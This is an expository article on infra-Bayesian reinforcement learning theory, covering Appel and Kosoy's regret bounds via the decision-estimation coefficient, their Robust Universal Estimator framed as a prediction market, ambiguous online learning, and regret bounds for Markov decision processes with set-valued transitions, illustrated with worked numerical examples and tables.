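Two corollaries nearly settle which classes are power-law learnable (infra-regret of order T^q or less on the worst law, for some q below 1).

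**Corollary 1** gives the positive half. Suppose the fuzzy DEC shrinks at least as fast as ε^a for some a > 0, and there is an estimator whose inaccuracy and optimism errors both grow more slowly than some power of T below 1. Then E2D learns the class. If β grows as T^b, α grows as T^c and δ is T^(−q), the exponent of the regret is the largest of

1 − a(1 − b)/2, c and 1 − q

With a = 1, c = ½, q = ½ and an inaccuracy that grows logarithmically, the regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the inaccuracy grew as √T, the exponent of T in the regret would rise from ½ to ¾.

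Corollary 2 shows that if the fuzzy DEC shrinks more slowly than ε^a for every a > 0, every algorithm's worst-case infra-regret eventually exceeds T^q for every q below 1. One such rate is 1/ln(1/ε), which is still about 0.07 at ε = 10⁻⁶. For this DEC, Theorem 1 would give a regret of about 4T/ln T with constant inaccuracy and a small optimism error. An agent could then learn the class in the limit, but not at a power-law rate.

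The condition on the estimator applies only to the positive half, and some classes can be learned without it. Suppose every pull of a lever also shows a picture drawn from an unknown distribution over infinitely many pictures that have nothing to do with the reward. An agent can ignore the pictures and learn the levers as usual, but an estimator that must predict the whole outcome can have an error proportional to T. A measure of mismatch that leaves out the pictures solves this problem. In general, if the DEC falls as a power of ε but no suitable estimator exists, the corollaries don't determine whether the class can be learned. They also don't cover a class whose DEC alternates between falling quickly and hardly falling at all as ε shrinks, because it meets neither condition.

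### The gap between the bounds

Appel and Kosoy compare their bounds for three rates at which the DEC might fall. The table adds to their comparison the exponents of the classical lower bound, which uses the constrained DEC instead of the fuzzy one. It leaves out estimation error and logarithms.

| DEC falls as | Upper bound for laws | Lower bound for laws | Classical lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
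| ε | T^(1/2) | None | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | T^(3/4) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | T^(5/6) |

Over a million rounds, the second row leaves a range from about 1,000 to about 32,000. The theorem only approaches the lower exponents for laws, because p in Proposition 3 must be slightly larger than the exponent of the DEC.

The first row matters most in practice, since a DEC proportional to ε is typical of well-studied problems. Linear bandits with credal sets are in this row, up to a logarithm, so the general theory gives no lower bound for them. Their only lower bounds come from special cases, such as Kosoy's examples for the dimension, S and R. The other two rows also occur in classical problems, such as Lipschitz bandits, where the arms are points in a d-dimensional cube and nearby arms have similar expected rewards. Their DEC falls as ε^(1/2) for d = 2 and as ε^(1/3)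 for d = 4.

If the DEC falls as ε^a with a below 1, the exponent in the upper regret bound is 1 − a/2, and the exponent in the lower bound approaches 1 − a/(2(1 − a)). For a of ⅔ or more, the lower exponent is zero or negative, so the lower bound is uninformative. The exponents differ by a²/(2(1 − a)), which shrinks quickly as a approaches 0. At a = 0.1, they are 0.95 and about 0.944. The bounds therefore agree best on the hardest classes, those with small a. This is why they can separate power-law learnable classes from the rest despite the gap at larger a.

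The classical upper and lower bounds nearly match. According to Foster and colleagues, both are T times the same DEC, up to logarithms, and differ only in the tolerance ε, which is about 1/√T in the lower bound and about √(Est/T) in the upper bound. The estimation error Est is at most of order ln N for N hypotheses, so with a million hypotheses and a DEC proportional to ε, the bounds differ by a factor of about 3.7. Either bound can be the loose one. In d-dimensional linear bandits, the lower bound gives √(dT), but the optimal rate is d√T. In ordinary bandits with K arms, the lower bound's rate of √(KT) is already optimal, and the estimation error makes the upper bound larger than necessary. Foster and colleagues leave open how to tell in general which case applies.

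Appel and Kosoy published their results at the Conference on Learning Theory in the summer of 2025. Searches up to October 2026 found no later work that narrows the gap for laws. In the classical line of work, *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) sharpens lower bounds on the loss that an algorithm exceeds with a given probability. Aryal and colleagues took a more practical approach in 2026, testing an infra-Bayesian agent on small problems without states.

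## Predicting outcomes when hypotheses are sets

E2D, the algorithm that turns estimates into actions, needs a forecast of every action's outcome distribution in every round. Bayes' rule can supply this forecast when the hypotheses are precise, but for laws, Appel and Kosoy had to construct a different estimator.

### Why Bayes' rule does not apply

Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed outcome. But a law gives a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, it might allow a lever to give a reward with any probability from 0.5 to 0.7.

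Picking one probability from the range does not work well. If we use the highest allowed probability, the law that permits every rate scores 1 on every outcome, so no observation can favor another law over it. If we use the lowest, the same law scores 0 and is eliminated after the first observation, although it is true of every environment.

Using the midpoint can favour a false law over a true one. Suppose the lever pays at a constant rate of 0.5, so the law "0.5 to 0.7" is true, and a rival law says the rate is exactly 0.45. Bayes' rule would treat the first law as a rate of 0.6, which is further from 0.5 than 0.45 is. After 10,000 rounds, the false law would typically outweigh the true one by dozens of orders of magnitude.

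### A market with one bettor per law

Appel and Kosoy call their solution the Robust Universal Estimator (RUE) and describe it as a prediction market. They build on earlier forecasting methods of this kind, including the defensive forecasting of Shafer, Vovk and Takemura (2005) and Kosoy's work on forecasting with incomplete models (2017).

Each law has a bettor, which is simply an amount of wealth and a rule for updating it. There are two extra bettors, one pessimistic and one uniform. Total wealth is always 1. The forecast q for an action is the distribution over outcomes that minimizes the wealth-weighted sum of these costs:

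- for a law's bettor, 2 × D²(q → the law's credal set), where D² is the one-sided squared Hellinger distance
- for the uniform bettor, 2 × D²(q, u), where u gives every outcome the same probability
- for the pessimistic bettor, c × (expected reward under q), where c is a small stake, normally √(ln 2 / T)

The agent then acts and observes an outcome o. Let ν be the distribution in a law's credal set that is closest to q. The wealth of the law's bettor is multiplied by

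√(ν(o) / q(o)) + D²(q → the law's credal set)

The uniform bettor follows the same rule with u in place of ν. The pessimistic bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + c × (expected reward under q − actual reward), so it grows when the reward is lower than forecast.

For example, suppose law A allows a lever to pay at 0.5 to 0.7, law B allows 0.1 to 0.3, and each bettor has half of the wealth. We leave out the other two bettors. The best compromise between the nearest rates, 0.5 and 0.3, is a forecast of about 0.398. (A Bayesian with these two rates as equally likely hypotheses would forecast 0.4.)

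| | Wealth before | After a reward | After no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law A's bettor | 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.458 |
| Law B's bettor | 0.5 | 0.437 | 0.542 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total stays at 1 because RUE chooses the forecast that minimizes a smooth function, and at the minimum a tiny step in any direction leaves the value unchanged to first order. A tiny step towards certainty that outcome o will occur lowers each bettor's cost at a rate equal to the proportion by which its wealth would grow if o occurred. These rates, weighted by wealth, must therefore add up to zero for every o, so the bettors' total gains equal their total losses whatever the outcome.

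This argument requires the forecast to give every outcome a positive probability, and the uniform bettor ensures that it does. Adding a tiny probability x to an outcome that had none reduces the uniform bettor's cost by order √x and raises the other costs by at most order x. Suppose the uniform bettor has a wealth of 0.001, and the rest belongs to laws under which a lever never gives a reward. The forecast then assigns a probability of about one in two million to a reward. If the lever does give one, the uniform bettor ends up with nearly all the wealth, because the reward refutes all of those laws.

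### Why the forecast can't stay wrong

Suppose there are 1,000 laws, law A is true, and the forecast for the lever is stuck at 0.4. The lever pays at 0.5, the allowed rate closest to the forecast. The wealth of law A's bettor is then multiplied by about 1.123 after each reward and 0.918 otherwise, so it typically grows by 1.5% a round. RUE divides half of the initial wealth equally among the laws, so this bettor starts with 1/2,000 of the total. At that growth rate, it would own everything after about 500 rounds and then exceed the total. No bettor can own more than the total, so the forecast must move before then.

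The bettor's wealth also grows if the environment uses another allowed distribution instead of ν. Credal sets are convex, so the rest of the set lies on the far side of ν from the forecast. The other allowed distributions therefore favour the outcomes that enrich the bettor at least as strongly as ν does. If the lever pays at 0.7, for example, the bettor's wealth grows by about 5.7% a round. The argument applies to each round separately, so it still holds if the environment changes the rate between rounds or reacts to the agent.

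In general, with probability at least 1 − δ, the logarithm of the true law's wealth grows by at least the sum of the squared distances from the forecasts to the law, minus ln(1/δ). With N laws, it can grow by at most ln(2N), because the bettor then owns everything. The squared distances therefore add up to at most ln(2N) + ln(1/δ), which is about 21.4 for 1,000 laws and δ = 10⁻⁶. Each forecast of 0.4 adds about 0.005, so with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁶ there are at most about 4,200 such forecasts.

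### Inaccuracy and optimism

The inaccuracy bound limits the sum of squared distances. E2D also needs the optimism bound because of cases like the lever that gives a reward of 0.8 while its law guarantees at least 0.7 and the forecast stays at 0.9. The law's bettor neither gains nor loses there, so it does not correct the error of 0.1.

With a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the pessimistic bettor's stake c is about 0.0083, so this error increases its wealth by about 0.083% a round. It starts with nearly half of the wealth and would hold all of it after about 840 rounds.

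In practice, RUE would forecast less than 0.9 in this example. If the market contains only this law's bettor and the pessimistic one, with equal wealth, the first forecast is about 0.697, because the pessimistic bettor's cost pulls it slightly below the allowed range. As the lever keeps paying 0.8, the pessimistic bettor loses wealth and the forecast settles near 0.7. It rises further only if the class contains a narrower true law, such as "0.78 to 0.82". RUE therefore learns which laws hold, but not necessarily how often the lever pays. That is enough for E2D, because neither bound penalizes a forecast for being too low within a true law.

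An estimator that averages past outcomes can do much worse. Suppose the arm's mean reward is 0.9 for the first 500,000 rounds and 0.7 for the next 500,000. The average is always in the allowed range, apart from noise, so its inaccuracy is nearly zero. But in the second half it falls slowly, from 0.9 to 0.8, and overestimates the reward by about 69,000 in total.

### The bounds for finitely many laws

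Theorem 2 states that RUE, with N laws and a suitable initial division of wealth, satisfies each of these bounds with probability at least 1 − δ:

inaccuracy ≤ ln(2N/δ)

optimism ≤ √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))

The bounds hold for every policy the agent might use and every environment consistent with a true law. Strictly, the optimism bound holds only for horizons of at least three rounds and in the limit where the uniform bettor's initial wealth goes to zero, but an initial wealth of 0.001 changes the constants only slightly.

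The optimism bound does not depend on the number of laws, because only one bettor enforces it. If that bettor's stake is c, the proof bounds the total overestimate by ln 2 / c + Tc, plus a term for chance. Errors persist for longer when c is small, and the bettor loses more wealth to random fluctuations when c is large. Setting c = √(ln 2 / T) makes the first two terms equal, and they sum to 2√(T ln 2).

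The inaccuracy of Bayesian updating on N precise hypotheses also grows with the logarithm of N. The wealth argument, applied to Bayes' rule with equal prior weights, gives ½ ln N + ln(1/δ), or about 17.3 for the values above instead of 21.4. The difference comes mainly from the square root in RUE's update, which makes wealth grow about half as fast as Bayesian weights. Another ln 2 comes from giving the pessimistic bettor half of the initial wealth.

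With precise hypotheses, the optimism bound follows from the inaccuracy bound. If the inaccuracy is at most β, the total overestimate is at most √(2Tβ).

The regret theorem for E2D gives a bound of 2T × DEC + optimism + 2Tδ. For example, if the horizon T is a million rounds, δ = 10⁻⁶, and the class has a fuzzy DEC equal to ε at tolerance ε, the theorem sets ε to the square root of inaccuracy/T, which is about 0.0046 for 1,000 laws.

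| | RUE, 1,000 laws | Bayes' rule, 1,000 precise hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 21.4 | 17.3 |
| DEC term | 9,260 | 8,310 |
| Optimism term | 6,920 | 5,880 |
| Failure term | 2 | 2 |
| Bound on regret | 16,200 | 14,200 |
| Average per round | 1.6% | 1.4% |

In this example, the bound is about 14% larger for prediction with sets than for prediction with precise hypotheses. Having a million laws instead of 1,000 would raise the bound only to about 17,600 if the DEC stayed the same. But larger classes often have a larger DEC, as bandits with more arms do. The bound is useful only over a long horizon. At T = 10,000 with δ = 10⁻⁴, it is about 1,400, or 0.14 per round.

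### Infinitely many laws

With infinitely many laws, ln N is infinite, so Appel and Kosoy run RUE on a finite selection of them. The covering number at radius r is the smallest number of laws in the class such that every other law is within Hellinger distance r of one of them, for every action. This distance is symmetric, so each credal set must lie within r of the other.

The true law may not be among those selected, and a law close to a true one may itself be false. Appel and Kosoy therefore fatten each selected law by adding every distribution within distance r of its credal sets. If the true law is within r of a selected law, the fattened law's credal sets contain the true law's, so the fattened law is also true. RUE's guarantee then applies, because one of its finitely many hypotheses is true. This step has no counterpart for precise hypotheses, because fattening a single distribution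 produces a set of distributions.

Fattening makes the forecasts less accurate. A distribution that fits the fattened law can be up to 2r away from the true one, which adds at most 8r² to the inaccuracy in each round. If there are finitely many outcomes, the estimator satisfies

inaccuracy ≤ 2 ln(2 × covering number / δ) + 8Tr²

for whichever r makes the right-hand side smallest. The optimism bound doesn't change.

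For example, a class could contain all laws that give each of two levers a range of payout rates. Each law is four numbers, the ends of the two ranges. For a million rounds, the best radius r is about 0.0007. Then 786 values are enough for each end, so at most about 380 billion laws cover the class. The inaccuracy bound is about 86 for δ = 10⁻⁶, four times the figure for 1,000 laws. If the DEC again equals ε, the DEC term only doubles, because ε depends on the square root of the inaccuracy bound. But the theorem limits how much evidence the agent needs, not its computing time, and running a market with hundreds of billions of bettors is clearly impractical.

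The number four is the dimension of this class, which measures how fast the covering number grows as r shrinks. The standard definition (the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension) is the limit of ln(covering number) / ln(1/r) as r goes to 0. The paper omits the logarithm in the numerator, which must be a misprint. In the example, the covering number is about (0.56/r)⁴, so the standard ratio tends to 4 but the printed one grows without limit. Appel and Kosoy also need the logarithm for their next step, where they conclude that the inaccuracy is at most of order ln(1/δ) + dimension × ln T, as it is for precise hypotheses.

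For linear bandits with credal sets, they bound the covering number by

(4 × (1/S + 1) × R × Z / r² + 1)^Z

so the dimension is at most 2Z. The sine S and the condition number R affect the inaccuracy only through a logarithm. If R is a thousand times larger, the bound on the inaccuracy rises by only about 14Z. A badly conditioned class is therefore not much harder to predict. What makes its regret bound large is the DEC, which is proportional to R in their bound.

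Some classes have infinite dimension. With three or more outcomes, a credal set can have any convex shape, and no fixed, finite number of parameters can describe every shape. A class that allows all of them needs a different treatment, such as restricting the estimator to simpler laws.

### Predicting sets of outcomes

RUE forecasts a single distribution even when the true law allows many, so the agent cannot learn from the forecast which other outcomes to expect. Its pessimistic bettor also depends on a particular reward function. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies a learner that predicts sets and has no reward to maximize.

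In each round, the learner sees a situation x, names a set of possible labels, and then observes one label. Each hypothesis h assigns a set of allowed labels h(x) to every situation, but no probabilities. In one of Kosoy's examples, the laws of physics and a car's design limit where the car can be a moment later, but the driver decides where it goes within those limits.

A prediction is correct if it contains the observed label and every label in it is allowed by the true hypothesis. There are two kinds of mistake:

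- An overconfidence mistake leaves out the label that occurs.
- An underconfidence mistake includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out.

The learner can't aim to recover all of h(x), because an allowed label may never occur. It also doesn't find out when it was underconfident. If it predicts "0 or 1" and sees 1, it can't tell whether 0 was possible.

This makes learning slower. Suppose there are infinitely many situations, and both labels are possible in all of them except one, where only 1 is possible. The learner doesn't know which situation is the exception, and the same situation may come up many times. A learner that always predicts "0 or 1" makes a mistake every time the exception comes up. A learner that predicts "1" in each situation until it has seen a 0 there can make a mistake in every other situation.

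A compromise is to predict "0 or 1" the first m times in each situation, then switch to "1" if no 0 has appeared. The learner makes at most m underconfidence mistakes, all in the exceptional situation. An overconfidence mistake takes at least m + 1 rounds in one situation and can happen only once there, because the learner then knows that 0 is allowed. Over T rounds, the learner therefore makes at most m + T/(m + 1) mistakes. With T = 10,000 and m = 100, that is 199, or about 2√T.

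Kosoy proves that √T is one of only three possible rates, up to logarithmic factors, when there are finitely many labels and one of the hypotheses is true. Two numbers determine which rate applies. The Littlestone dimension L is the number of mistakes that the best learner makes in the worst case if it sees the whole set h(x) after each round. The ambiguous Littlestone dimension AL is the corresponding number if it sees only one label. The conference version of the paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2026), gives the result in this form:

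| L | AL | Mistakes over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Finite | Bounded |
| Finite | Infinite | About √T |
| Infinite | Infinite | Proportional to T |

The fourth combination can't occur, because L is never larger than AL. In the example, L is 1 and AL is infinite. Ordinary online learning, where each situation has one correct label, allows only the first and last rates. The middle rate also occurs in apple tasting, a problem in which a learner judges whether apples are good and finds out the truth only about those it tastes. Kosoy shows that every apple tasting problem translates into an ambiguous one with the same optimal number of mistakes.

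For a finite class of N hypotheses, L is at most log₂ N, but AL can be as high as N − 1. If the example has 1,000 situations, any of which may be the exception, an adversary can force every deterministic learner to make 999 mistakes over a million rounds. A learner that saw the whole set each round would make at most one. Randomizing predictions can reduce the number of mistakes, but only by a factor that doesn't depend on T.

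RUE avoids this problem because its task is easier. In the example, always forecasting label 1 has an inaccuracy of zero, since every hypothesis allows that label everywhere. RUE's forecast only has to be close to something that the true law allows, whereas Kosoy's learner must also predict what actually happens.

These results don't yet apply to laws, because Kosoy's hypotheses are sets of labels instead of sets of distributions over labels. She leaves open the version with sets of distributions, as well as the case where no hypothesis is true. Early attempts at the latter suggest that the classical methods do not work there.

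## Regret in Markov decision processes with set-valued transitions

When an agent's actions affect its next state, a law has to cover transitions as well as rewards. An infra-MDP, also called a robust MDP or a supra-MDP, gives each action in each state a credal set of transition distributions instead of a single distribution. The best earlier regret bound for learning an infra-MDP grew as T^(2/3) over T episodes. Appel and Kosoy used the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) to reduce this to √T, but their algorithm is too slow to run.

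### Infra-MDPs

An episode has H steps. At each step the agent sees one of S states, picks one of A actions, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and sees the next state. The law assigns each combination of step, state and action a credal set of distributions over pairs (reward, next state). The environment picks a distribution from that set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far, including in earlier episodes.

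As before, each episode is one round of the bandit framework. In each round the agent chooses a Markov policy, which gives a distribution over actions for each step and state. The law's credal set for a policy contains every distribution over complete records of the episode that the environment can produce by picking from its transition sets.

An agent that knows the law can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Let V_h(s) be the reward it can guarantee from step h onwards if it is in state s, with V equal to 0 after the last step. Then

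V_h(s) = max over actions a of [min over μ in the set for (h, s, a) of the average of r + V_{h+1}(s′)]

where the reward r and the next state s′ follow μ. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes an algorithm for the finite-horizon case. It also covers the case of an infinite horizon with a discount factor, where some optimal policy uses the same rule at every step.

### Merging the states of an ordinary process

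An infra-MDP can correctly describe an ordinary Markov decision process with more states. For example, a machine can be good, worn or broken. Running a good machine breaks it with probability 0.1 and wears it with probability 0.3. Running a worn machine breaks it with probability 0.3. A run gives a reward of 1 unless the machine breaks. Servicing a good or worn machine gives a reward of 0.6 and makes it good. A broken machine gives no reward for one step and is then good again.

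Suppose the agent can see only whether the machine works, so that "good" and "worn" merge into one state. No ordinary two-state process describes what it sees, because the chance of a breakdown depends on how long ago the agent last serviced the machine. But the law "running a working machine breaks it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3" still holds, because the chance of a breakdown is 0.1 × (1 − w) + 0.3 × w, where w is the probability that the machine is worn, given everything the agent has seen.

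The same construction works for any process. For each merged state and action, we take the action's outcome distribution in every original state that was merged into that state, and add all mixtures of these distributions.

The table compares plans for a three-step episode that starts with a good machine. The agent follows the plan whenever the machine works.

| Plan | Guaranteed by the two-state law | Expected reward on the real machine |
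|---|---|---|
| Run, run, run | 1.74 | 2.34 |
| Run, service, run | 1.82 | 2.34 |
| Service, service, run | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| Best plan for an agent that sees all three states | Not available | 2.43 |

An agent that knows only this law chooses "service, service, run". It earns more than its guarantee of 1.90, but 0.33 less than the best plan for the full process.

A learning agent can do better, because narrower two-state laws are also true. The machine is always good at the first step, so the chance of a breakdown at that step is exactly 0.1. The chance is at most about 0.17 at the second step and about 0.20 at the third. Under the law with these narrower ranges, always running the machine guarantees 2.33. If the agent's class contains every two-state infra-MDP, it must earn an average of nearly 2.33 or more to have low infra-regret on all of them. That is almost as much as the best plan in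 the table that uses only the merged states.

### A game whose opponent moves unseen

Appel and Kosoy note that an infra-MDP is equivalent to a zero-sum stochastic game, in which two players' moves together determine the rewards and the next state. The agent picks the action, and the other player picks a distribution from the credal set. The agent sees the resulting reward and state, but not the distribution.

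The agent therefore can't learn in the simplest way, by exploring until it knows the transitions and then planning with them. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, point out that an agent that can't see the opponent's moves can't learn the transition function even from infinitely many episodes. The opponent may also hold back some moves until late.

In an infra-MDP, the environment may pick its distribution after it sees the agent's action, whereas in the games that Tian and colleagues study, both players move at the same time. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, stress that moving second gives the opponent an advantage, which lowers the benchmark. A regret bound for infra-MDPs therefore does not imply the same bound for simultaneous games.

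As with the refillable urn, where the maximin value depended on whether the ball could react to the agent's coin, the value here depends on whether the opponent can react to the agent's action. Suppose the agent earns 1 for guessing which side of a coin the opponent is hiding. The simultaneous game has value 0.5, but the infra-MDP has value 0, so every policy has zero infra-regret. But an agent that always guesses heads against an opponent who always hides tails falls 500 short of the simultaneous benchmark over 1,000 episodes.

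Appel and Kosoy describe the setting of Tian and colleagues as a special case of their own, but this holds only for games in which the opponent moves second. In other games, an agent could treat each mixture of actions as a separate action, as Kosoy does for repeated games, but a fine grid of mixtures contains many actions. With the best grid spacing, Appel and Kosoy's bound grows as T^(2/3) for two original actions and as T^(3/4) for three.

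The conversion works better in the other direction. We can define one move of a simultaneous opponent as a complete response rule, which specifies a distribution for every action the agent might take. The simultaneous game then has the same value as the infra-MDP. The number of response rules is enormous, but the regret bounds of Tian and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues don't depend on the number of the opponent's moves. However, their opponents commit before each episode to a rule that depends only on the step and the state, while the environment in an infra-MDP may react to the whole episode so far.

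### A lock that nobody can learn to open

Tian and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can compete with the best fixed policy in hindsight. For every episode length H ≥ 2, they construct a game with at most two states per step, two actions for the agent and four for the opponent, in which the regret over T episodes is at least of order min(√(2^H × T), T). The regret therefore grows in proportion to T until T reaches about 2^H.

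The game works like a combination lock. Each step has a good room and a bad room, and the agent starts in a good one. The correct action in a room depends on the room's label and on that step's secret bit, which is the same in every episode. A correct action in a good room leads to the next good room. Any mistake keeps the agent in bad rooms for the rest of the episode. Only the last good room gives a high reward.

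The opponent randomly swaps the room labels in each episode, so the agent can't tell which track it is on. Its only useful feedback is the reward at the end, and it can't tell from a low reward which step went wrong. Like the box with two buttons, the lock is effectively a bandit with 2^H arms, one for each code. The best policy in hindsight enters the right code every time.

Infra-regret avoids the exponential bound because no infra-MDP on the visible rooms both describes the lock and guarantees the high reward. After a mistake, the agent gets the low reward in the last room whatever it does, and this can happen in a room with either label. In any infra-MDP that describes the lock, the sets for the last step depend only on the label and the action, so they must allow the low reward for every label and action. The maximin value is then no higher than the low reward, so an agent that never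 opens the lock has no regret.

The benchmark does not require the agent to open the lock. But if the laws can include hidden states, such as which track the agent is on, a law can guarantee the high reward for a particular code. A class with one such law for each code is again exponentially hard to learn.

### The earlier bounds

Tian and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm with sublinear regret against the value that the agent can guarantee. For each step and state, it estimates the reward still to come and runs a separate adversarial bandit algorithm over the actions. The reward for each bandit algorithm is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The estimates include a bonus for rarely visited states. The full algorithm doesn't need to observe the opponent's actions, because it estimates values for states and not for combinations of both players' moves.

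The difficulty lies in how to average old and new observations. An opponent may change its behaviour, so the algorithm gives recent episodes more weight. A setting G controls how much more, and the regret is at most of order

√(G × H⁵SAT) + HT/G

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. An earlier algorithm for training two copies of an agent against each other used the equivalent of G = 1. The second term is then proportional to T, so the bound is useless against an arbitrary opponent. A large G makes the second term small, but it increases the first because the algorithm effectively averages over fewer observations. For T of at least H³SA, the best choice gives

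H² × (SAT²)^(1/3)

up to logarithmic factors. Here S is the largest number of states at any step.

The bound also covers several opponents, because the agent can treat them as one opponent who makes a joint move. Ten opponents with four moves each have about a million joint moves, but the bound does not depend on this number. When the agent can see the opponent's moves, another algorithm from the same paper has regret of order √(H⁵SABT), where B is the number of moves available to the opponent. This grows more slowly with T than the first bound, but with a million joint moves the factor √B is about 1,000.

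In 2013, Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor studied agents that learn by acting in the robust process itself, but in a narrower setting. As Appel and Kosoy describe it, each credal set either contains a single distribution or equals a set that the agent already knows. In the machine example, the agent would know the range from 0.1 to 0.3 in advance and would only have to learn where the environment uses a fixed probability instead.

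Other research on learning in robust MDPs typically assumes that each set is a ball around a central distribution and that the agent trains on the central process, for example in a simulator, before being deployed in the real world. This requires a simulator accurate enough for the real transitions to lie within the balls, whereas Appel and Kosoy want agents that can learn without a simulator.

### How the √T bound works

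Appel and Kosoy prove that some algorithm has infra-regret of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, on every 1-bounded infra-MDP with given H, S and A. An infra-MDP is 1-bounded if, in some environment consistent with it, the expected remaining reward never exceeds 1, whatever the agent has done and will do. This limits the reward the law can guarantee, but the agent may earn more. For example, a law that allows any reward from 0 to 1 at each step is 1-bounded because the environment may always give 0, but the agent could still earn a total of H.

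The proof applies the general regret theorem, which requires a bound on the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) and an estimator that forecasts outcomes. The proof adapts both to processes with states.

The general theory compares the forecast for a whole round with the law's credal set. For infra-MDPs, Appel and Kosoy instead compare them at each step. For a given policy, they measure the squared one-sided Hellinger distance from the forecast of the next reward and state to the law's set at each state and action. They then add up these distances, weighting each by the probability of that state and action under the forecast. To simplify the outcomes, they replace a reward of r with a random reward that is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, which leaves the expected reward unchanged.

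**The DEC.** With this measure, the fuzzy DEC at tolerance ε is at most

2√(2(HSA + 1)) × ε

The tolerance ε has to be outside the square root, because otherwise the general theorem would give regret of order T^(3/4) instead of √T. An ordinary bandit with K arms has a DEC of order ε√K, so in this respect an infra-MDP resembles a bandit with HSA arms, one for each combination of step, state and action. In an earlier proof for ordinary MDPs, Foster and colleagues had the agent randomize between several Markov policies, but Appel and Kosoy show that a single one is enough.

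The bound on the DEC requires forecasts that change continuously with the policy and that could have come from an environment interacting with that policy. For instance, a forecast can't include an action that the agent's policy never takes.

**A smaller class of laws.** The estimator is harder to construct because the class of all 1-bounded infra-MDPs has infinite dimension. Appel and Kosoy therefore estimate only *partial halfspace* infra-MDPs. For each step and state, such a law has a recommended action, a number f(s′) between 0 and 1 for each possible next state, and a threshold c. The recommended action may lead to any distribution that satisfies

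average of r + f(s′) ≥ c

and the other actions may lead to anything at all.

Every infra-MDP has a surrogate of this form. We can construct it from the values that the agent computes when it works backwards. The recommended action is the best one for the original law, f is the guaranteed value of the next state, and c is the guaranteed value of the current one. For the machine and the range from 0.1 to 0.3, the surrogate's conditions while the machine works are as follows (with f equal to 0 after the last step):

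| Step | Recommended action | f if the machine works next | f if it is broken next | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Service | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Service | 0.7 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | Run | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

(To make the example 1-bounded, we would divide all rewards and values by 3.) The surrogate doesn't restrict what happens if the agent runs the machine at step 1 or 2, but it still guarantees 1.9.

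The regret bound carries over from the surrogate to the original law for two reasons. First, every distribution that the original law allows also satisfies the surrogate's inequality. Second, following the recommended actions guarantees at least the original maximin value. So in any environment consistent with the original law, the agent's shortfall from that value is no larger than its infra-regret under the surrogate.

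Inequalities made learning hopeless in the 200-dimensional example, but they are less of a problem here because each state has only finitely many actions to try.

Appel and Kosoy build an estimator for partial halfspace laws using ideas from their prediction market. Its total mismatch with any true law is at most of order HS², up to logarithms. This matches a rough count of the unknowns, since f has S values for each of the HS combinations of step and state. In total, the estimator overestimates the reward by at most order H√T, up to a factor that depends on the failure probability.

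The general theorem then sets ε to √(HS²/T), ignoring logarithms, and the main term in the regret is

2T × 2√(2HSA) × √(HS²/T) ≈ 5.7 × H√(S³AT)

The estimator's optimism adds only about H√T. Most of the dependence on the number of states comes from the estimator, which contributes a factor of S, while the DEC contributes √S.

### When the new bound is better

The two bounds use different reward scales. Tian and colleagues allow a total reward of up to H per episode, which accounts for one factor of H in their bound. Dividing by H to match Appel and Kosoy's scale leaves H(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3). The new bound is smaller when

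S^(3/2) × A^(1/2) × T^(1/2) < (SA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

which simplifies to T > S⁷A. For 10 states and 4 actions, this is 40 million episodes.

The next table gives the number of episodes after which each bound falls below a given average loss, for H = 10, S = 10 and A = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is for an ordinary MDP whose transitions may differ from step to step. The classical rate for such an MDP is √(HSAT) over T episodes when the total reward is at most 1.

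| Average loss per episode | Earlier bound, T^(2/3) | New bound, √T | Ordinary MDP, √T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 320,000 | 1.6 million | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 40 million | 40 million | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 40 billion | 4 billion | 4 million |

The crossover is only a rough guide because it depends on the sixth power of the ratio between the constants in the two bounds. If the new bound's constant is twice the old one's, the crossover rises by a factor of 64, to about 2.6 billion episodes. For small problems and moderate accuracy, the earlier algorithm has both the better guarantee and the shorter running time.

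The regret bound is larger than the classical rate by a factor of S√H. This corresponds to a factor of HS² in the number of episodes, and HS² is 1,000 in the table. Ordinary MDPs are a special case of infra-MDPs, so no algorithm can beat the classical rate on the whole class. These results leave open whether the extra factor is necessary.

This gap affects whether merging states is worthwhile. Suppose an agent could learn either an ordinary MDP with S states or an infra-MDP that merges them into s states. The bound for the merged process is smaller only if S > Hs³. With H = 10 and s = 10, merging reduces the number of episodes that the bounds require only if S exceeds 10,000. Merging also lowers the benchmark, as the machine example showed. It mainly helps agents that can't write down or observe the detailed states, because the classical bound doesn't apply to them.

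### The search for a fast algorithm

In every episode, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm has to find the best trade-off between reward and information over all Markov policies, and they don't claim it is efficient. With H = 10 steps, S = 10 states and A = 4 actions, there are about 10⁶⁰ Markov policies that don't randomize. In 2025, they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can have regret proportional to √T times some polynomial in H, S and A.

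The work of Liu and colleagues on simultaneous games gives a partial answer. Their efficient algorithm in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* adapts to how much the opponent changes. Its regret grows as the smaller of

√T + (CT)^(1/3) and √(LT)

where C measures how much the opponent's policies vary and L counts how often it switches policy. Both are at most of order T, and the worst case is again T^(2/3). Over a million episodes with five switches, √(LT) is about 2,200, while T^(2/3) is 10,000.

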